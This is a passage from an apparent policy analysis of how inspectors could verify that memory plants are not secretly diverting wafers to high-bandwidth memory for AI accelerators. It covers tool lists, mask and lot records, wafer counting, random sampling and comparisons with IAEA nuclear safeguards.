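This kind of check is worthwhile for missiles, which are metres long, but wafers are much harder to tell apart. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams whatever is on it. Even if it held 1,000 HBM dies with 20,000 vias each, which is a generous count, replacing the silicon in those vias with copper would add little more than a tenth of a gram, less than the ordinary variation from wafer thickness. A cargo scanner would not help either, because it resolves details of about a millimetre and the vias are 5 micrometres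 wide.

Finished products are easier to recognise. An inspector who could open boxes would be able to tell a tray of HBM stacks from a tray of server modules. But a plant can ship whole wafers instead, and this is becoming common. The Korea Herald's *Wafers will stay in Korea, while advanced packaging and R&D move closer* reports that SK Hynix plans to make DRAM wafers in Korea and ship them to Indiana for stacking and testing from 2029, and quotes a Korean professor of semiconductor engineering as saying that "the wafer is easy to move."

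Electricity use would not reveal a switch to HBM. If consumption rose in proportion to the number of manufacturing steps, a plant that moved entirely from DDR5 to HBM would use about 3% more power, and a partial switch would add less. A change of process node or a weak month of sales could easily change consumption by more than that.

Chemical deliveries are slightly more informative. Makers etch the vias with two gases, sulphur hexafluoride and octafluorocyclobutane, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For Through-Silicon Vias*. Chip plants also use both gases for other work, so an inspector would have to look for a rise in quantity. Some ordinary memory packages have copper bumps, so deliveries of copper plating solution are ambiguous too. The glue and carrier wafers that support a thinned wafer are more distinctive, but suppliers deliver them to the site that does the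 thinning, which may not be the DRAM factory.

Import records are probably the best signal available without entering the plant. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments use customs data to look for imports beyond what declared facilities need. A company that claims to make only DDR5 would stand out if it bought many deep silicon etchers, temporary bonders and thermocompression bonders. The method works less well for a country with its own toolmakers, or for a company that bought its machines long ago. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that CXMT had a large stockpile of tools as protection against tighter export controls. A machine already in a warehouse when an agreement took effect would not show up in later import records.

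### The clean room and its tool list

Inspectors inside the fab could ask for a list of machines and check it on foot. Wasil and colleagues suggest using floor area or the number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips a plant can make. They add that inspectors who found extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced lithography tools, could work out what kinds of chip the plant can produce. In a memory plant, inspectors could estimate maximum total wafer output this way, but not how it is split between HBM and commodity DRAM, because both use the same lithography on the same nodes.

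Inspectors could look for machines that a DRAM line lacks before conversion, such as temporary bonders and the deep silicon etchers used to make vias. A row of these etchers would need an explanation in a plant that has declared only single-die DDR5 or LPDDR5X. Research is one possibility, but a research line needs only a few machines. If such a plant does its own via work, an inspector with a tool list could therefore disprove the second premise by walking through the plant.

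Inspectors would learn very little more by watching the wafers move through the factory, because the wafers travel between machines in closed pods and a via, less than a tenth as wide as a human hair, is too small to see.

Thinning is weak evidence of HBM production too, because memory companies normally have grinders for thinning commodity dies. Phone memory packages, for example, often contain several thin dies joined by wires along their edges. HBM core dies are usually thinner, but some commodity dies come close. Inspectors would learn more from the temporary bonders and the machines that expose the vias.

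Server memory with stacked dies, or 3DS memory, is a harder case, because making it takes nearly all the same machines as making high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Micron began supplying samples of a 256 GB DDR5 server module whose dies are stacked and connected by TSVs, according to I-Connect007's *Micron Redefines AI Performance With Sampling of 256GB DDR5 Server Module*. A company that makes such modules can truthfully say it needs via etchers, carrier wafers and bonders for ordinary computer memory.

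Only the largest ordinary memory modules need through-silicon vias (TSVs), which connect stacked dies. AnandTech's *Micron Introduces 128 GB DDR5-8000 RDIMMs with Monolithic 32 Gb Die* describes 128 GB modules built from unstacked 32-gigabit dies, without TSVs. Micron claimed these were up to 24% more energy-efficient than competitors' stacked modules. As makers fit more memory on each die, they can build larger modules without stacking. Inspectors could therefore compare a plant's TSV capacity with its sales of stacked modules and ask what any excess is for.

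A plant may have far more TSV capacity than it needs for an innocent reason, such as losing a customer. When HBM orders fall, a maker may use the wafers for DDR5 and leave the TSV machines idle. TrendForce listed TSV capacity shifting back to conventional DRAM among the reasons for its pessimistic price outlook for the second half of 2025.

Other products also use vias. Camera chips were among the first, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but their vias are tens to hundreds of micrometres wide, and makers cut them from the back after joining the wafers. HBM's vias are narrower, and an engineer could tell from a machine's settings which kind of via it was making, but those settings are among the things a company would least want to show a visitor.

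If a plant openly makes both HBM and commodity DRAM, inspectors can't tell from its tool list whether it is cheating. The plant is already known to make HBM, so the violation would be making more than the declared amount. To detect that, inspectors would have to count wafers.

### Vias made somewhere else

A fab inspection can miss the via machines if the vias are made at another site. The HBM on sale today uses the via-middle sequence, which can be done only in a semiconductor fab, according to the lecture slides *3D Integration* (Chen, 2025). The alternative, via-last, makes the vias after the wafer is complete, and a contract packaging company can do it.

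The fab that makes the vias does not have to be the one that made the transistors. TrendForce's *Increasing HBM Capacity to Sustain Market Share* (2024) passed on a Korean newspaper report that SK Hynix planned to start wafers at its plant in Wuxi, China, send them to Korea for EUV lithography, and return them to Wuxi for the remaining steps, because American export rules kept EUV machines out of China. SK Hynix did not confirm the plan, but the report said the company had done something similar after a fire in Wuxi in 2013.

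SK Hynix's M15 fab in Cheongju may be another example. The company makes DRAM mainly in Icheon but was adding TSV capability at M15. It did not specify which TSV steps it ran there. If they included via etching, half-finished DRAM wafers were travelling between the two cities.

A state could split the work in the same way, with one fab building the transistors and capacitors and another adding the vias and wiring. The first fab would then have exactly the same tools as a DDR5 plant. Every transfer would risk contaminating or damaging the wafers. The shipments would also be suspicious, because an ordinary DRAM fab has little reason to ship wafers without wiring, but an inspector at the gate would have to open the pods to see that the wiring was missing.

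Via-last production would remove even that trace, since the fab would send out wafers that look finished. Several groups are working on it:

- Kawano and colleagues joined four DRAM wafers and etched a single set of vias through all of them, cutting through silicon, oxide and aluminium in turn. This replaces the separate via work on each wafer and needs no bumps.
- The BBCube process, presented at Future Memory and Storage (2024), an industry conference, also thins and stacks the wafers first and makes the vias last.
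- Intel, the Taiwanese manufacturer PSMC and SAIMEMORY, a subsidiary of SoftBank, have built a nine-layer stack with vias made after bonding. They are aiming for a prototype by 2027 and mass production in 2029, according to TrendForce's *PSMC Joins Intel, SAIMEMORY to Demo 9-Layer Via-in-One Architecture* (2026).

None of these is in volume production, so at present via-last is a concern for agreements that would last into the next decade.

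Even then, the maker could not use ordinary DDR5 wafers, because the designer has to leave room for the vias and put metal where they will make contact. Copper expands more than silicon when heated, which strains the silicon around each via, so transistors have to stay out of a "keep-out zone". Each die in the Intel and SAIMEMORY stack has about 13,700 vias inside oxide-filled trenches, and each via touches two or three metal rings in every layer, according to captions released by the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip conference. These features take up a lot of space. TrendForce's article gives an estimated die area of 171 square millimetres and the captions give 1.125 gigabytes per die, which works out to about 0.05 gigabits per square millimetre, a third of the density of SK Hynix's HBM3.

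Inspectors can identify HBM from the design of the die, regardless of the order of the steps or where the vias are made. If a fab does only the steps that HBM shares with ordinary DRAM, the only evidence inside it is the mask set and the pattern on the wafers, so an inspection that checks only the tool list will not detect HBM production.

### Masks, lot records and staff

Lithography machines usually print a mask's pattern at a quarter of its size, so a 5-micrometre via is about 20 micrometres wide on the mask and easy to see with an ordinary microscope. An inspector would need to examine only one or two well-chosen masks from a set of dozens to see the size of the die and any space left for vias.

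A plant may hold an HBM mask set that it has never used. Memory companies keep masks for old products and engineering trials, and a company that sells HBM from one plant may store masks at another. The factory's software is better evidence of use. Wafers move through a fab in batches called lots, usually of 25, and the software holds a route for each lot, which lists every step in order and the machine that does it. A route that included the via steps would stand out from one for single-die DDR5 but look more like one for stacked server DRAM, so inspectors would have to check the masks too.

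A cheating government can also falsify records, so inspectors should compare records from different sources. They can check a lot's recorded route against the logs of the machines on it, and check both against a wafer from that lot. Keeping false records consistent with thousands of real wafers would take considerable work, though a plant that expected inspections could prepare for them.

Outside records are scarcer for memory than for processors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitors could work with the companies that sell chip-design software and with the foundries that make other companies' chips, because foundries learn a good deal about the designs. A memory company designs and makes its own dies, so no outside foundry has a second set of records. The base die is a partial exception, since an unexplained order for base dies at an outside foundry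 would be hard to disguise. But Hsu lists Samsung as making its own, and a state with a domestic foundry could also make base dies itself.

Inspectors could also learn from people with access to the fab. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. Hundreds of engineers at a fab, and the outside technicians who service its machines, would know that some lots were undergoing via steps. Wasil and colleagues caution that a determined government might stop employees from contacting the inspectors, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews to counter this.

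### Identifying a wafer or a die

Wasil and colleagues also propose that inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production. This is the strongest test for memory, and it can work almost from the start because ordinary DRAM and HBM wafers differ from the first lithography step onward.

An examiner has to look at a die's layout as well as its size to tell HBM from DDR5. By Wu's figures for die size, a 24-gigabit HBM die should be about as large as a DDR5 die of 32 to 35 gigabits made on the same process, and Micron makes a 32-gigabit DDR5 die.

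The number of vias is more reliable. A single-die DDR5 chip has none, while an HBM4 core die has over 20,000. A die for stacked DDR5 (3DS memory) has some, but it should need far fewer than an HBM die because it has so few data connections. Counting vias can therefore distinguish HBM from 3DS memory, which a tool list can't do. The method works only on wafers that already have vias, or where the examiner can see the space left for them.

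*Advanced 3D Imaging Approach to TSV/TGV Metrology and Inspection* (2025) compares the usual inspection methods. Optical microscopes are cheap and do not damage the wafer, but they mostly show only the surface. Electron microscopes show much finer detail, but the sample needs a vacuum and a conductive coating, and the examiner has to cut it to see inside. X-ray microscopes show the shape and alignment of vias without cutting, but they are expensive and slow.

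X-rays are accurate enough for this purpose. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) shows a scan of an Nvidia P100, an early data-centre chip with HBM, in which details of 0.7 micrometres are visible, including the bumps and vias. An HBM via is about seven times as wide. The paper warns that X-ray images are less clear when neighbouring materials have similar densities and when many layers overlap. This is a serious problem for finding small cracks, but it should matter less for counting vias, because the copper in them is much denser than the surrounding silicon.

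In the table, the times are rough estimates based on ordinary laboratory practice, with the equipment and a trained operator already in place.

| Method | What the examiner learns | Condition of the sample afterwards | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical microscope, front of the wafer | Die size, layout, space reserved for vias | Intact | Minutes |
| Infrared microscope, through the back | Whether there are copper vias, and roughly how many | Intact | Minutes to an hour |
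| X-ray microscope | Number, depth and spacing of vias | Usually intact | Hours |
| Cutting, then electron microscope | Via dimensions, and the size of the memory cells, which indicates the process node | Destroyed | About a day |
| Removing and imaging every layer | The whole circuit | Destroyed | Weeks or longer |

Commercial laboratories routinely do the slower kinds of work. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and sells the results, obtained a Samsung server module in August 2024. Its *Samsung D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 Memory Floorplan Analysis*, published in August 2025, identifies a die from that module by maker, part number and process node. The year between those dates mostly reflects a publishing schedule, so it is a poor guide to how long the identification took. TechInsights also took apart an HBM stack from an AMD accelerator. The stack is easy to distinguish from server memory,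 and *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* documents its 12 memory dies, vias and bumps.

Inspectors need to know only what kind of product a wafer holds, so they can skip the slowest method, which is to remove and image a chip's layers. Proving that a chip contains no hidden circuits is much harder. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which covers that problem, calls this method lengthy and says that X-ray methods able to image a whole chip without harming it are still at an early stage. It also suggests a way to avoid destroying every chip, called cut-and-choose, in which the verifier takes apart a random sample that the maker can't predict. Good results on the sample are evidence about the other chips. A memory inspection could sample wafers in the same way, and the number needed would depend on how small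 a diversion the inspectors want to catch.

Inspectors must choose the wafers themselves and sample the whole production line. If the plant picks the samples, it can leave out any wafers it wants to hide, and even a perfect microscope won't reveal them. Inspectors must also allow for the possibility that those wafers are in an undisclosed part of the building.

### Trade secrets and managed access

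A memory company would have good commercial reasons to refuse inspectors, because one from a rival country could seriously harm it by learning its process recipes, its yields and the names of its customers. The layout of the vias is a particular problem because each HBM maker keeps it secret, but it is also the best evidence of what a die is. Joining materials are sensitive too. SK Hynix developed the moulding compound for its stacks with the Japanese company Namics, and competitors do not have it.

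The secrecy objection is weaker for products already on sale. Competitors can buy an accelerator and take the HBM stack apart, or pay TechInsights for the results. But they can't buy the recipe for each step, the yield, or the design of next year's product. So secrecy is a strong argument against letting inspectors read the machine settings, but a fairly weak one against letting them look at a finished wafer of a current product.

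A similar conflict arose under the Chemical Weapons Convention, since chemical companies also have secrets. Wasil and colleagues describe routine inspections by the OPCW, which enforces the treaty. Inspectors tour the site, agree on an inspection plan, examine the plant and then review its records. The frequency and intensity of inspections depend on how dangerous the chemicals are.

The Convention sets out a procedure called managed access for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number or percentage of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it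 has hidden is unrelated to a violation.

The rule on sample analysis would also work quite well for memory. An instrument could count the vias in a wafer and report only whether there are more than the declared product should have, without showing the inspector where they are. The plant could cover screens that show recipes and hide its yield figures, and still let inspectors pick any wafer pod on the line.

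The host would worry that such an instrument secretly stores images, and the inspectors would worry that the host has tampered with it. To address both concerns, the two sides could first test it together on known DDR5 and HBM wafers, then keep it sealed between visits. I know of no such instrument in use for memory wafers, though the measurement is standard.

Managed access has a weaker record for surprise visits than for routine ones. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Inspectors may also have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site. That may be acceptable for a chemical plant, where residues are hard to remove. But the silicon in a pod of 25 wafers weighs about 3 kilograms, and a plant could clear its suspicious lots long before the 108 hours were up. Etchers and bonders are much harder to move. Inspectors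 watch the exits while they wait, but an agreement covering wafers would need a much shorter delay or inspectors permanently on site. Wasil and colleagues say continuous monitoring could be used for semiconductor plants as well as data centres.

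## How small a diversion would matter, and whether wafer counts would show it

An inspector who can recognise an HBM wafer still has to come across one, and the odds of that depend on how many wafers a state would need to divert. The third premise is that diverting even a small share of a plant's output would matter. A rough calculation supports this, suggesting that about 1% of the wafers from a large DRAM plant could supply the memory for thousands of AI accelerators a month.

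### From one wafer to eight accelerators

The figures below are for a hypothetical plant. They are based on HBM3, the memory on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, because the MIRI draft agreement measures clusters in H100-equivalents.

1. A 16-gigabit core die at SK Hynix's HBM3 density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre covers 100 square millimetres.
2. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 640 such dies, after subtracting the incomplete ones at the edge.
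3. If half of them end up in a working stack, the wafer supplies 320 useful dies, or 40 stacks of eight.
4. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, or five stacks, so one wafer supplies eight H100s.

The 50% overall yield in step 3 accounts for dies that fail on the wafer, dies that crack during thinning and good dies lost in bad stacks. A newcomer would probably have a lower yield. At 20%, the low end of what CXMT reportedly achieves on HBM3E, a wafer gives 16 stacks, enough for about three accelerators.

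A plant that diverted 1,000 wafers a month could supply up to 8,000 accelerators a month (96,000 a year) at 50% yield, or 3,200 a month (38,400 a year) at 20%. The base dies for the stacks would take roughly 60 more wafers a month at 50% yield.

Newer accelerators carry much more memory than the H100, so the same wafers would equip fewer of them. By the figures in Patel and colleagues, a month's 640 terabytes would supply about 3,300 chips with 192 gigabytes each, like those in Nvidia's GB200, or 625 of the planned Rubin Ultra. Each of these chips can also do far more computation than an H100. They use memory faster than HBM3, though, and a plant new to HBM might not be able to make it.

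AI Frontiers estimates that China will make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70% of the packaged accelerators work. These figures are consistent only if "dies" means whole stacks, since 7 million divided by eight and multiplied by 0.7 is 612,500. Seven million core dies in eight-high stacks would equip fewer than 80,000 accelerators. If the estimate does refer to stacks, diverting 1,000 wafers a month, which would yield 480,000 stacks a year at 50% yield, would add about 7% to China's HBM output, which the country is trying hard to expand.

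The four steps above leave out accelerators that fail after packaging. At the 70% yield, memory for 8,000 accelerators would produce 5,600 working ones.

### How many accelerators would matter

The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster applies to memory as well as computing capacity. Scher and colleagues set the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes, or 80 of the stacks in the example. Two wafers would supply that many stacks at 50% yield, and five would at 20%. At 50% yield, one pod of 25 wafers could supply the memory for a dozen illegal clusters.

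A cluster just above the limit can't do much, however. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations that make up training). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take two years to get there. At the same rate, about 390 H100s would take a month, and their memory would come from 49 wafers, or two pods. The 8,000 accelerators from a month of 1% diversion would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much computation, so those accelerators could repeat its training run in less than a week.

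Those 8,000 accelerators would also be hard to find, because they would fit in a building that draws less than 10 megawatts, the minimum for reliable detection by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s.

The quantity looks much smaller next to what the largest AI companies own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A full year of diversion at 50% yield would equal about half a percent of that. It would fill roughly one data centre of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size that Scher and colleagues call hard to hide. So the third premise is clearly true if the aim is to keep everyone below the draft's training limit. If the aim is only to stop a secret programme from rivalling the largest companies, a 1% diversion at one plant would have to continue for years or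 be repeated at several others.

Some states may already have more HBM than diversion could provide. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies stockpiled around 13 million stacks from Samsung before the December 2024 American export controls took effect. A plant diverting 1,000 wafers a month would take 27 years to supply as many.

The memory can't be made into accelerators without 8,000 processor dies and a place to package them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates this kind of packaging, with no alternative of comparable scale or yield. An agreement that firmly controlled either step would prevent the accelerators from being built, whatever happened in the DRAM plants.

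The number of logic wafers involved is small, though. The H100's processor die covers 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer, and 8,000 of them would take some 130 wafers before any losses. A state with its own advanced foundry would have far fewer wafers to hide there than in the memory plant. It could also stockpile HBM until it left the agreement. It could then build accelerators faster, even if it had built no illegal ones while it was a member.

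### Counting bits

Suppose a state diverts 1,000 wafers a month from a plant that starts 100,000. Scher and Thiergart recommend physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including inventory audits, to catch unauthorised production, and rate this as highly feasible within a year. Whether auditors would notice the missing 1% depends on what they count.

Output is the easiest thing to count. Auditors could multiply the wafers started by the dies on each wafer and the usual yield, and compare the result with the memory shipped. If 1% of the wafers were diverted, shipments would fall 1% short. But a fall in yield from 90% to 89.1% would have the same effect, as would moving 3.3% of the wafers from LPDDR5X to GDDR7, which stores about 70% as much in the same area. Unsold stock makes the comparison even less precise. Memory makers do not publish monthly yields, so the size of normal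 swings in yield is a matter of judgement, but on a recent process node they are very likely larger than 1%.

Auditors could add up many months of wafer counts, and the random swings would partly cancel out. That wouldn't help if the plant had claimed a slightly low yield from the start, because the same false figure would account for the shortfall every month.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has the same trouble with powders and liquids. Its safeguards glossary defines "material unaccounted for" (MUF) as the gap between the book inventory and the physical inventory:

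MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock the operator finds at the end. No one can measure powders and liquids perfectly, so the IAEA expects the result to differ from zero. It expects a standard uncertainty of 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel.

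In a large plant, a small percentage uncertainty can be a large amount of material. For a plant that separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Inspectors who audit a memory plant by bits face a similar problem. If the uncertainty is 1%, a shortfall of 1,000 wafers out of 100,000 is one standard deviation, and honest plants would show a shortfall that large quite often.

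### Counting wafers

The IAEA has a stricter rule for items it can count one by one, such as fuel assemblies. For these, material unaccounted for should be zero, and any difference calls for an investigation.

Wafers can be counted too. Product wafers carry engraved identity numbers, and the fab's software tracks every lot. Inspectors could therefore keep a wafer account, checking that the wafers entering the plant match those finished and shipped, scrapped, or still on the line. If wafers spend about three months in the fab, 300,000 are inside at any time, in 12,000 pods. A month's diversion would remove 40 of those pods. Inspectors could check a random sample of pods against the software's record of their locations, rather than count all 12,000 by hand.

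Scrap is the first weak point in wafer counts. Wafers break and machines ruin whole lots, so a plant could falsely report 1,000 good wafers a month as scrap. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring the plant to keep every scrapped wafer until they have read its number and watched someone crush it. Crushing a wafer makes it useless, but plutonium in scrap can still be used, so the IAEA has a harder job accounting for scrap.

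Test wafers are a bigger problem. Manufacturers run test and "dummy" wafers through their lines to monitor and improve their processes, according to the *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. Some are new, and others have been used before, then stripped and polished. An older article in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest gives a range from one test wafer for every six product wafers to three for every one. At those ratios, a plant that starts 100,000 product wafers a month would run about 17,000 to 300,000 test wafers. The 1,000 wafers in the example would be about 6% of the low figure and 0.3% of the high one.

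Reuse of test wafers makes the count harder. The same article puts reclaimed wafers at 25% to 30% of all test wafer use, and as much as 70% at the best companies. An inspector comparing purchases of new silicon with wafers entering the line would find many more entries than purchases, even at an honest plant. A cheating plant could buy extra product-grade wafers and record them as test wafers.

Numbering the test wafers as well would fix this. Another article in Semiconductor Digest recommends engraving each one with a permanent identity number and tracking it in the same software as the product wafers, including while it is at the reclaim company. The advice is for fab operators, so an agreement that required it would ask plants to adopt a practice their own industry already recommends.

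The concealment methods on the IAEA's list would also work for cheating on a wafer account. A state may overstate shipments and discards or understate receipts. It may also borrow material from another site during an inspection, or replace missing items with dummies. The last two methods would work well with wafers, since a pod of blank silicon looks like any other pod, and a company with several memory plants could move a few hundred pods between them in a day. Inspectors would need to read the numbers engraved on the wafers and visit a company's plants at the same time. They would also need an independent figure for incoming wafers, such as the silicon makers' sales records.

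### Wafers that are present but misdescribed

Even a perfect wafer count can't detect a plant that records its HBM wafers as DDR5, because no wafers are missing. They appear in the account at every stage, from entering the plant to leaving for the packaging building, but under the wrong name.

The comparison with nuclear accounting starts to fail here. Plutonium is already the material of concern when the IAEA first weighs it, and the main worry is that some will be removed. A blank wafer could become either ordinary DRAM or HBM, and the work done inside the declared plant is what makes it forbidden. The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility is a closer match, because it covers undeclared production of weapons-usable material as well as removal of declared material. A memory plant that secretly makes HBM is more like an enrichment plant that secretly makes weapons-grade uranium than a store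 that is missing a drum of nuclear material.

If 1,000 wafers are falsely recorded as DDR5, they produce no DDR5 to sell, which would eventually leave a gap in customer and shipment records. But this gap is again 1% of bits, which the plant could blame on yield.

Inspectors therefore have to look at some of the wafers. If a fraction *f* of the wafers are HBM and the inspectors examine *n* wafers chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is

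1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

because each wafer has a chance of 1 − *f* of being innocent, and all *n* have to be innocent for the plant to escape. At *f* = 1%, a 95% chance of detection takes 299 wafers. At *f* = 10% it takes only 29. With an infrared microscope, 299 wafers would take between a few days and two weeks on one instrument working around the clock. The plant might refuse to put half-finished wafers back on the line after someone had handled them outside it, but they would be 0.3% of a month's production.

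The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the total. When it isn't, the exact method uses the hypergeometric distribution, as described in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019), a paper on the approval of measuring instruments in Europe. If 1,000 of 100,000 wafers are HBM, the exact method gives a sample of 298 wafers instead of 299. If only two are HBM, the formula gives about 150,000, more than the plant makes in a month, while the exact method gives about 77,600.

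The table applies this to a plant that starts 100,000 wafers a month and makes all the diverted wafers in one month. The last column assumes 50% yield.

| Accelerators supplied | Why this number | HBM wafers at 50% yield | HBM wafers at 20% yield | Random wafers for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The draft's limit for unmonitored clusters | 2 | 5 | About 77,600 |
| 390 | Enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month | 49 | 122 | About 5,900 |
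| 8,000 | 1% of the plant's wafers | 1,000 | 2,500 | 299 |
| 100,000 | A data centre that is hard to hide | 12,500 | 31,250 | 23 |

Sampling is thus very good at finding large diversions but far too weak to enforce the draft's own limit on clusters. Poor yield helps the inspectors, since an inexperienced producer has to divert more wafers to make the same amount of memory. At 20% yield, memory for 8,000 accelerators takes 2,500 wafers, and 119 random samples would probably include at least one of them.

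Inspectors also need much larger samples when violations are rare. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers a case where 10,000 to 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion violate the rules. To have a 90% chance of finding one, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips. Checking wafers in the fab takes much less work than checking chips after they have spread around the world, because each wafer contains hundreds of dies.

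An examiner may also fail to recognise an HBM wafer. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a paper on finding nuclear warheads on satellites, accounts for such misses with κ, the probability that one inspection identifies a warhead. For wafers, *f* in the formula becomes κ*f*. If inspectors checked only for vias and half of the HBM wafers did not have them yet, κ would be 0.5 and the sample would have to double to 598. Comparing the printed pattern with the declared design would avoid most of this loss. The satellite paper also assumes no false alarms, which is a less safe assumption in a plant that also makes stacked server memory.

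### When the sample is not random

Every figure above depends on each HBM wafer being as likely to be selected as any other. But fabs do not mix their wafers randomly, and the plant's owner has a strong incentive to interfere with the selection.

All 25 wafers in a lot are normally the same product, so inspectors who examined all 300 wafers in 12 pods would effectively have only 12 samples. At *f* = 1%, their chance of finding HBM would be 11%. For a 95% chance, they would need to examine one wafer from each of 299 pods.

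The plant may also keep its HBM lots away from inspectors, in storage or in an undeclared part of the site. An agreement would therefore need both sampling and a wafer count, because a sample can only show that the wafers on the list match their descriptions. Showing that the list is complete requires a count combined with outside figures for incoming silicon. According to Baker's history of nuclear verification, the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

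A plant can also cheat by making HBM between inspections, for example from June to October if inspectors come every March. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in a single action, from a protracted one, in many small amounts. A memory plant could do either. Making 12,000 HBM wafers in one month raises *f* to 12%, and 24 random wafers would be enough to catch it, but only if inspectors sampled that month's production. Spreading the same wafers over a year keeps *f* at 1% but leaves evidence on the line all year. Unannounced visits at random intervals, or inspectors who live on site and draw a few wafers a day, would deal with both.

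If inspectors choose samples from a computer list the plant maintains, they are also trusting the plant's software to list every pod. They could instead choose by physical position, for example by picking a shelf in the storage system at random and reading the numbers on whatever is there.

Even an imperfect sample may deter a state from cheating. The satellite paper points out that inspections should be judged partly by a violator's risk of discovery, and a government may not accept a one-in-five chance every month of being caught breaking a treaty.

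### Significant quantities and timely detection

The number of wafers inspectors need to examine depends on how large a diversion they want to catch and how soon. The IAEA has set figures for both in nuclear safeguards.

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. According to Baker, the IAEA takes enough samples to have a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

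The timing comes from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for material in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time available for detection should roughly match these figures. Baker reports that in practice the IAEA uses intervals of 1, 3 or 12 months.

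A similar rule for HBM would have to specify a number of wafers and a deadline. At *f* = 1%, inspectors who examined 25 random wafers a month would have a 22% chance of finding HBM in the first month, 53% after three months and 95% after a year. After a year, the state could have memory for 96,000 accelerators. If inspectors examined 100 wafers a month, they would reach 95% in three months, when the state could have memory for 24,000.

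The 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium is based on what a bomb needs, but no physical fact sets a threshold for wafers. A cluster with half as many accelerators can still finish the same training run in about twice the time, whereas half the plutonium needed for a bomb isn't enough to make one. If dangerous AI comes to need less computation over time, a limit of 1,000 wafers might be sensible when states sign the agreement and far too high five years later, so the treaty body would need the power to lower it.

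The deadline is less certain too. When the IAEA estimates conversion times, it assumes that the state already has every facility it needs and has made and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The equivalent assumption for HBM would be that the state has a secret store of processor dies and an undeclared packaging line. This assumption is reasonable for a country with an advanced foundry outside the agreement's control, but very pessimistic for one that depends on TSMC.

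## How quickly a firm that already makes HBM can shift output

The fourth premise is that a state could complete the switch before others could respond. A state with an established HBM maker has the best chance, because the firm already has the designs and trained staff, and often the machines. Such a firm would probably need four to eight months to get usable HBM stacks out of a line that was making DDR5, provided that the TSV and stacking tools were already in place. If it had to buy and install them, it would more likely need nine to 18 months. A newcomer such as CXMT needs far longer.

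Companies do not publish how long a complete switch takes, so I estimated both ranges from one published production time and several conversions that the trade press covered in 2025 and 2026.

### The parts of switching time

A firm that wants to move a DRAM line to HBM has five things to do:

1. Design the core die and have a mask set made.
2. Buy and install the tools for making vias, thinning wafers and stacking dies.
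3. Prove the process, by running trial wafers and adjusting the machines until enough dies and stacks work.
4. Run the product wafers through the fab.
5. Thin, stack and test the dies.

An established maker can skip the design work only if it already has an HBM design for the line's process node. SK Hynix sells HBM made on 1b, so one of its 1b lines making DDR5 could use an existing design. Samsung skipped 1b for HBM, so one of its 1b lines would need either an upgrade or a new HBM design. Copying an existing mask set should take weeks, but a new design takes much longer. Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 and plans to start making its successor, HBM4E, in the first half of 2027, according to *삼성전자 내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean report on the company's October earnings call.

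SK Hynix's M15X fab gives some idea of how long tools take to install. In January 2026, *With this year's memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead* (Park, 2026) reported that the company had begun fitting out the first clean room in October 2025 and planned to reach mass production by February 2026. The first phase was to run about 10,000 wafers a month, and Park gave mid-2027 as the date for full use, at about 50,000. Four months from the first machine to the first production wafers is fast, especially as M15X needed all the equipment of a DRAM fab, not just the via tools. But TrendForce had reported a pilot line there in September 2025, so some of the work may have started earlier.

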